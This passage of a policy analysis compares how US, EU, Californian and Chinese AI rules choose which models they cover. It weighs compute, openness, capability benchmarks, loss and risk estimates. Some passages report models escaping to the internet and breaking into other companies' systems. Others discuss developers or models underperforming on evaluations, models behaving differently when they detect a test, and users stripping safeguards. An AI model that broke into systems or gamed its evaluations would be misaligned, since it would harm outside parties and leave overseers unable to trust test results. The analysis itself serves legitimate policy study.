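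The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing, and it does not mention open models.

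The exemption for open models comes from the framework, which the administration finished by its 1 August deadline and discussed with companies on 4 August. The text is unpublished, so outsiders know of it only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the administration wants voluntary submissions only from makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) gave a similar account the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the framework also explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

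Companies may find it hard to tell whether the trigger applies to them. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought Meta and SpaceX might fall outside. A developer can ask the government for a ruling but can't check it against a published standard.

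Although the review is voluntary, industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in name only.

#### Reasons for exempting open models

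Officials have explained the exemption only briefly. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the government supports open models and wants a flexible framework, because rigid rules can be out of date within 48 hours of passing. This account comes from *美国不查中国AI了！* (2026), a summary of other reports by the Chinese technology site 快科技, so the wording may not be exact. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American-made open models after recent alarm about Chinese ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the broader aim as managing security risks without losing the technology race to Beijing.

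Lobbying probably contributed to the exemption. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials wanted as retaliation for copying American models through distillation. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety review.

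A framework built on cooperation was never likely to attract Chinese developers like Moonshot or Alibaba, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials have considered other tools, such as trade restrictions. But a Chinese developer can still publish a model without prior review, and Americans can download it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks the framework could give such developers a boost that the administration doesn't want.

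#### Criticism of the exemption

MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During security testing, an outside tester's mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from testing because of a business decision about distribution. The example illustrates the principle well, but it may not show what the framework changes in practice, since Meta's closed models might not have met the capability threshold either.

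Supporters of the exemption often argue that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is true but a fairly weak reply, because the developer of a closed model can notice and respond. A better reply is that the order's test measures what a model can do, and finding that a model is good at hacking is useful even if users can remove its safeguards. Testing before an open release could also give defenders more time to prepare.

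The exemption also can't be defended on the grounds that most open models trail the closed ones and the government has therefore usually seen their abilities already. The capability trigger alone would excuse the developer of an open model well behind the frontier from submitting anything, because the model wouldn't be state-of-the-art. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model is near the frontier, which is when the test is most worthwhile.

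According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August previews, so many of them can't read the text that exempts them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public.

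The exemption may not last. On 13 August, nine days after the meetings, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the administration was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) had also reported that exempt models could face review later if their abilities jumped. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the questions still open.

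### SB 53 and China's public-service test

California's SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, just as selling access does. A large American developer that trained an open model above the law's compute threshold would therefore have to publish its risk assessments, even if the federal framework excused it from testing.

The same duties still affect open and closed developers differently in practice. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may notice a serious incident in its logs, while an open developer mostly learns of one from the news or from users. SB 53's rules on protecting weights are easier to apply to both, because they concern unreleased weights, which an open developer also has to protect until it releases them.

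China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without serving the public there. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

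The interim measures have no separate rule for open-source developers. A laboratory that only uploads weights seems to fall outside them, but it is covered once it opens a chatbot that runs on the same weights. Moonshot, for example, has to comply for its Kimi chatbot, whether or not the measures cover the model files it publishes. Draft AI laws that Chinese scholars published in 2024, which have no legal force, would have reduced the liability of people who offer AI free and open source if they explained its functions and risks.

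Limiting duties to services offered to the public exempts researchers and makes enforcement easy, since a regulator can find a popular chatbot and order its operator to change it. But it does not address a person who downloads weights and misuses them in private, or protect users in other countries, who make up much of the audience for Chinese open models.

### One open-weight model, from developer to app

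Suppose an American company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that generates text and images. It publishes the weights under an open-source licence and doesn't charge for them.

The developer becomes the model's provider under EU law when it uploads the weights for Europeans to download. It qualifies for the exemption, so it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. In California, the model is far below SB 53's threshold, but the state's transparency act, which no longer has a user threshold, requires the developer to build hidden labels into the pictures.

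In the EU, a site that hosts a model isn't its provider, because the European Commission assigns that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model. California is stricter with hosting sites. AB 853, as enacted in October 2025, applies from January 2027 to sites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download. These sites may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required labels. Because the ban covers only knowing violations, a site with a million models can wait for complaints instead of inspecting every upload, so a malicious uploader may go unnoticed for some time.

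#### The company that modifies the model

In the EU, a medical software company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider itself if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. The table applies this rule to several cases.

| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of original | Result under the rule of thumb |
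|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^22 | 0.5% | Not a provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 42% | Provider, with duties for the modification only |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 38% | Provider of a model above 10^25 in total |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | Not a provider, although the total is above 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^20, to remove safeguards | 0.0003% | Not a provider |

The company will normally be in the first row. If it did enough training to reach the second, it would document its own changes and the data it added. The original model's developer is exempt, so nobody would have to document the original model, and a customer would get an account of less than a third of the training.

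The third and fourth rows give odd results. In both, the finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including the compute used to train the original weights. A provider that starts from existing weights has to count that earlier compute, so the modifier in the third row faces the presumption of systemic risk. In the fourth row, the original developer stayed below the threshold and the modifier isn't a provider, so nobody has to assess the model, even though it would be presumed to pose systemic risk if one company had trained it.

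The last row is more worrying because someone can make an open model much more dangerous with very little compute, and such a change will almost never meet a threshold based on a share of compute. The Commission could still apply its underlying standard, since removing safeguards may change the systemic risk significantly, but it would first have to find the person and then argue against its own rule of thumb.

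A modifier may also be unable to find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used. In that case, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With our 6 × 10^24 model, the modifier would become a provider after about one-sixtieth of the training that the ordinary rule allows. Open-source developers can keep the exemption without publishing their training compute, which could create paperwork for the small companies that build on their models.

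SB 53 is more lenient toward companies that modify existing models. It covers a company only if that company's own training passes the compute threshold, so fine-tuning someone else's very large model isn't enough.

#### The cloud service and the app

A cloud company that sells access to the unmodified model doesn't become its provider in the EU, because the developer has already put the model on the market. But the cloud company can watch for abuse and close accounts, which the developer can't do. MacCarthy wants the government to use this control. If a model failed a mandatory safety assessment, the US could ban hosting sites and large cloud companies from offering it, though it couldn't eliminate every copy. That would probably keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary businesses. A foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could still find the files and rent servers abroad,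 as MacCarthy partly concedes by calling for cooperation with China.

Governments can also put duties on cloud companies by making them liable for the models they host. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A host could reasonably promise to monitor its own servers, but guaranteeing the security of a model that another company trained is much harder, so many hosts would probably have stopped offering Chinese models.

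Finally, another company puts the model into an app for patients. In the EU, that company is the provider of an AI system and has whatever duties apply to that kind of system, while the original developer keeps the duties for the model. But if the developer clearly barred distribution and use of its model in the EU, the app's maker becomes the provider of the model too, and has to summarise training data it has probably never seen.

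In China, a company that offered the app to the public would be the service provider under the interim measures. Under the country's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, app stores must also ask whether a new app generates content and verify its labelling materials.

### Models used only inside the company

A rule based on the distribution channel does little to regulate a model that nobody outside the company can use, though such a model can still harm outsiders. According to Xinhua, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. Meta disclosed an incident involving its Muse Spark model only on 5 August, almost a month after it began selling access to the model.

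The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. The European Commission interprets this exclusion narrowly in its guidelines. It treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that built a general-purpose model and used it only to decide on loans would be covered, because the decisions affect its customers' rights.

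The rules are harder to apply to an AI laboratory that uses an unreleased model to automate its research. If the model wrote most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, a regulator could call that work essential to the product. If the laboratory only used the model to look for better training methods, the research exclusion would probably apply. The rules are clearer when the laboratory intends to sell the model later, because the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout.

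The American framework has a similar limit. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, according to Axios. These are serious controls on internal use, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a company that intends to keep a model to itself has no release date. The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026), which described the Hugging Face breach as exposing that gap.

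China's interim measures don't apply when a company uses a model only internally, because the company isn't offering a service to the public. SB 53 goes furthest, because it requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use even for models they never intend to sell or publish.

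## Measured capability and assessed risk

Compute, revenue, user numbers and distribution channels are indirect signs of danger. A legislature could instead tie duties to what a model can do, or to the harm people expect it to cause. These two triggers are different, though easy to confuse. A very capable model can pose little risk if few people can misuse it.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a duty begins, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. Article 3 of the EU AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

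### Equal ability, unequal risk

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to calculate expected harm:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Each term is one scenario, with p its probability over a period such as a year and s the harm it would cause.

Suppose two developers have models that are equally good at hacking. One sells access only to customers it has vetted and watches for abuse. The other lets anyone use its model and has weak safeguards. The figures below are invented.

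| Scenario | Harm if it happens | Vetted access: probability | Vetted access: expected harm | Open access: probability | Open access: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals shut down a hospital's computers | $20 million | 2% | $0.4 million | 40% | $8 million |
| Attackers cause a regional power cut | $5 billion | 0.01% | $0.5 million | 0.2% | $10 million |
| Total | | | $0.9 million | | $18 million |

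A capability threshold treats the two models alike, although the second has 20 times the expected harm. A risk threshold of $5 million a year would cover only the second, and its developer could get below the threshold by vetting customers. The expected harm would also fall if hospitals improved their own security, even though the model stayed the same.

A single figure for expected harm can hide a difference that matters to governments. A one in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $10 million, but many people would worry more about the disaster. Regulators in other industries therefore often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

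### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Some of those limits are precise. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

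Koessler and colleagues think that AI rules should in principle be based on risk thresholds, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to apply such thresholds directly. They propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A government or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then traces how a model could lead to harm and works out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer then tests each new model for the ability, which is much easier than estimating the risk again.

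Suppose a government will accept an added risk of one in 10,000 a year of a deadly biological attack, and analysts believe that ten people a year seriously attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success without AI. An AI model could then raise each person's chance to about one in 91,000 before the added risk reached the government's limit. If there are actually 100 such people, the model could raise each person's chance only to one in 500,000. The government would have set its capability threshold too high because it underestimated the number of attackers, even if it had measured the model's capability correctly.

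This approach still has advantages over choosing a worrying ability by intuition. It lets a regulator hold hacking and biology to the same standard by expressing both dangers in deaths or dollars. It also makes a company decide how much risk it will accept before it has a finished model it badly wants to sell. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict if, for example, no malicious person has access to the model.

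There are serious objections to basing decisions directly on risk estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from. The information needed is also split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to attack. A company that can't release a model above a certain level of risk has a reason to produce a low estimate, and it could lower the result at many steps of a complicated calculation. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single expert controls the final figure.

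Even with perfect risk estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues found limits in other industries and countries that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year for an accident that kills 1,000 people. That spread is a good reason for governments to set the limit openly, since otherwise each company sets it for everyone else.

#### Have the estimates improved?

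Recent work has improved measurements of ability more than estimates of the probability of harm. The British and American government tests of Chinese open models, for instance, show in fair detail how well those models can attack a network, but they don't measure how often criminals try.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring risk. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 5% to 15%. It would then add one successful attack a century if there is one serious attempt every ten years, but one a year if there are ten attempts a year. The experiment doesn't show how often people would attempt an attack, and the simulation may also leave out whatever makes the real task hard.

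In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an unusually close look inside Anthropic at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR reached conclusions about risk, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. If people with that much access to one company are unsure, a regulator shouldn't expect to get a reliable probability of catastrophe from a developer's paperwork. Koessler and colleagues' advice to let risk estimates inform decisions without settling them still seems right.

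### High-impact capabilities in EU law

The EU already bases some legal duties on capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Evaluators can also assess those capabilities directly with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve and includes no list of dangerous abilities, so the best models would meet it even if they were all harmless. The definition also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced".

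#### The Joint Research Centre proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out how a regulator could apply the definition. It belongs to the same series as the study on counting users and likewise doesn't represent the European Commission's position.

One proposal measures capability with a basket of six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short programming tasks, and the other two test whether a model can work as an agent on longer jobs in software and machine learning. A benchmark qualifies if it is widely accepted, covers something the others don't, and still separates the best models from one another. Running it should also cost no more than roughly $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than roughly three days.

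The calculation starts with a table of many models' scores on every benchmark. The regulator puts the benchmarks on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination serves as a measure of general ability. In a demonstration with 33 models and four benchmarks, it accounted for 69% of the variation in scores.

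The demonstration used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, as the cutoff. The table shows how to calculate its overall score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, with ten possible answers per question | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
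| MATH level 5 | The hardest level of a mathematics test | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model that scores at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. The four weights are almost equal once the benchmarks share a scale, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that uses an unweighted average.

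Hobbhahn and colleagues rank the models statistically but leave the choice of cutoff to the enforcement authority. They set the cutoff at GPT-4o only as an illustration, and said that by July 2025 a more realistic cutoff would be OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A cutoff can also separate very similar models. Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the demonstration, and would have crossed the cutoff if it had scored about 1.6 percentage points higher on the science questions.

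Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the cutoff every six months. A regulator that kept using the original MMLU test, for example, would soon be unable to tell the leading models apart. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI, which puts the highest legitimate score at around 93% because some questions contain errors.

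The proposal does what the Act's definition requires, and it would count gains from better algorithms or reinforcement learning that a compute total misses. But it doesn't measure danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that coding tests would be useless for assessing biological ability, and they leave aside whether their method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk.

### Could one number be enough?

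Epoch AI's capability index already combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale. In a common form of the method, the expected result is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that once the difficulties are known, testers can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has taken. That would suit a regulator, because old and new models rarely take all the same tests.

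The estimate has a margin of error, which matters near a cutoff. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a duty began at 155, the model could fall on either side. A law could apply the cutoff to the top of the range, which would cover more models, or to the bottom, which would cover fewer.

Different versions of the index can also give different scores. Anthropic has its own version, built on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and according to a companion note, *Epoch AI*, its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Lawmakers would have to name the version and specify who runs it. They would also have to accept that two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in biology or hacking.

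#### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, which is equivalent to pretraining loss, with lower values being better. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

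Loss has an advantage as a trigger because a developer can track it during pretraining. Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as the only limit because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. His examples and their figures appear in Faisal's (2026) news report, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the index.

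| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that stopped developers from going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss may have that ability too.

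Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's objections, notes that a limit on loss could push developers to rely even more on those stages. Reinforcement learning, which is used in them, has alignment problems of its own.

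Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, but one treats it as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same secret text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own code, so other companies can't reproduce them.

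Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. His forecast is a reason for caution at that point, and perhaps for a round of testing, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which safeguards to require. According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability index that includes later training with measures of how well models can evade safety monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

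### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 selected models by compute and training cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that selecting models this way could give the public "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

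He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

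His point about small models is strong. Evo 2, a DNA model released the following year, used about a fiftieth of the compute that SB 1047 set as its main threshold. Meeting his objection would require tests of particular dangerous abilities. A general capability index wouldn't be enough, since a model that reads only genetic code can't take a test of academic knowledge.

The argument that a model's risk depends on where it is used is weaker against SB 1047. Whether a model screens loan applications or sorts holiday photographs matters a great deal for discrimination and privacy. But the bill was about catastrophes, and a person can plan an attack at home with an ordinary chatbot. Developers also train general-purpose models before most of their uses exist, so they can't base security or early testing on those uses.

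Newsom didn't say which trigger he would have accepted. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still selects models by compute, so it also leaves out small, specialised ones. But it mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a crude trigger does less damage.

### Difficulties with evaluation as a trigger

#### Deciding who has to be tested

If a law required evaluations only for models with dangerous abilities, nobody could tell which models it covered without evaluating them first. The duty to evaluate therefore needs another trigger. Compute can be the first filter, and a cheap screening test can be the second.

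Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest screening in stages. A developer first runs MMLU-Pro, which most developers do anyway, and stops if the model scores below 65%. Otherwise it runs the science and mathematics tests, with example cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Only models that reach these cutoffs need the expensive agent tests. In the demonstration, the first test alone would have exempted 19 of the 33 models from further testing.

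One of those 19 was DeepSeek-R1, among the strongest reasoning models of its time. It scored 49.9% because it kept reaching its length limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the fault and warned that there might be others like it. A regulator that relied on the score would have excused a leading model from further testing.

A screening test therefore has to be lenient, and somebody should check surprising results. It also has to measure abilities relevant to the danger. A test of general knowledge would exempt almost any specialised biological model, so those models need a separate screen, perhaps based on what is in their training data.

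#### Developers who test themselves

If a high score brings new duties, a developer that has to run its own tests benefits from a low one. It could train the model to do badly on the relevant benchmark, or make little effort to get good results from the model when testing it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score damages a company's reputation, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. They would also forbid training on the test questions, give exact instructions for running each test, and replace the developer's result with the regulator's if the regulator gets a much higher score using the same methods. The reputation argument works fairly well for tests of mathematics and programming, but it fails for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, because no ordinary customer wants a high score on those and a low score is good publicity.

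Outside testing is a better way to assess dangerous abilities, provided the testers can see enough and report what they find. When METR worked at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on evidence it had to leave out. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and a law could address it by requiring the tester to give the full report to a regulator in confidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, though for now this depends on Anthropic's willingness to let them in.

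#### Abilities that tests miss

Failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence about a model's capability than success, because the test may have been poor. Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and improving the software that lets the model act. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of programming, hacking and AI research, because elicitation affects the results so much.

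Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one.

Testers with limited access may also miss dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to carry it out. A commenter in the 2024 discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the British government's testers had only shallow access to that model, and worried that users with more time would find abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase.

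A law can make it less likely that a dangerous model passes its tests by giving testers a version without refusals, along with the time and tools a determined attacker would have. It can also set the legal threshold some way below the ability that would be dangerous, and require new tests when better tools appear. These precautions also place duties on some developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

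#### Results that arrive late

Testers can't measure a finished model's abilities until training ends. By then, someone may already have stolen the weights, and the developer may have been using early versions for its own research. Developers can test partly trained versions, but a model's abilities can still improve considerably in the last stage of training.

Forecasts could make some duties apply earlier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents will do on a benchmark. Some predict the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as the main component of many benchmark results, and derive the score from it. The European Commission has discussed similar forecasting with companies that signed its code of practice. According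 to Digital Watch, a central proposal would require providers to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest level of systemic risk.

A rule could then require a developer to tighten security before training if there is, say, a 10% chance that the next model will cross a capability threshold. The developer would normally make this forecast, so an outsider would need to check it. Forecasts based on past trends can also be wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of about seven.

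## Combining criteria, and matching them to duties

Every trigger misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones. Most laws therefore combine several, and how they combine them determines which mistake becomes more common.

### Four ways to combine triggers

A law can cover only developers that meet every condition, as California's SB 53 does for its upper tier, which requires both a large training run and more than $500 million in revenue. It can instead cover developers that meet any one condition, as China does for companion services with one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. Another approach is to use an easily measured criterion to select which models to assess. Or the law can presume that the selected models are dangerous until their developers show otherwise, which is roughly how the EU uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

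Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Two cheap tests each flag 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. A looser version of one test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones, so 455 models go to a detailed assessment. Of the 95 dangerous models among them, the assessors identify 80, wrongly clear five and can't decide about ten. Of the 360 harmless ones, they clear 300, wrongly call ten dangerous and can't decide about 50.

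| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Detailed assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap test | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| Both tests required | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Either test sufficient | 4 | 324 | 0 |
| Loose filter, then assessment | 20 | 10 | 455 |
| Loose filter as a presumption | 10 | 60 | Up to 455 |

Requiring both tests spares most of the harmless models but misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. Accepting either test catches more of the dangerous models but spares fewer of the harmless ones. The last two rows use the same filter and the same evidence, and differ only in how they treat the 60 undecided models. The duty doesn't apply to those models if the regulator has to prove danger, but it does if they are presumed dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. Such a presumption is reasonable when the duty costs much less than the harm it might prevent.

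Combining tests helps less when they fail on the same models. Compute and training cost both miss efficient developers, so a law that applied when either test was met would cover few more models than a law that used only one. Adding a capability test or a user count would cover more models, because each fails for different reasons.

Detailed assessments also need staff. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each assessment took three people two months, the unit could complete 72 a year if it did nothing else. That would cover the 32 or so models that Kumar and Manning expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026, but it is far fewer than 455.

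A law can also release developers from duties later. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest exempting a model from some requirements if it has been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. This could work for a closed model whose developer monitors its use, but a lack of known incidents is much weaker evidence for an open-weight model.

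### The EU's presumption in practice

A company that plans to train a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, normally before training starts. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

The company can argue in the same notification that its model should be an exception. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the company. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the tools the model will use. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a company with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one with a model at 9 × 10^25. Before rejecting the argument,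 the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision and hear the reply. The full duties apply in the meantime.

A successful rebuttal is provisional. If the facts change substantially, for instance because further training made the model much stronger, the company has to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This matters because a company that notifies before training can only forecast what its model will be able to do.

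#### Designation below the threshold

The Act puts any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities in the top category, whatever its compute, but in practice the Commission has to find such a model itself if it is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts official benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only after passing that threshold or heavily modifying a model already in the top category.

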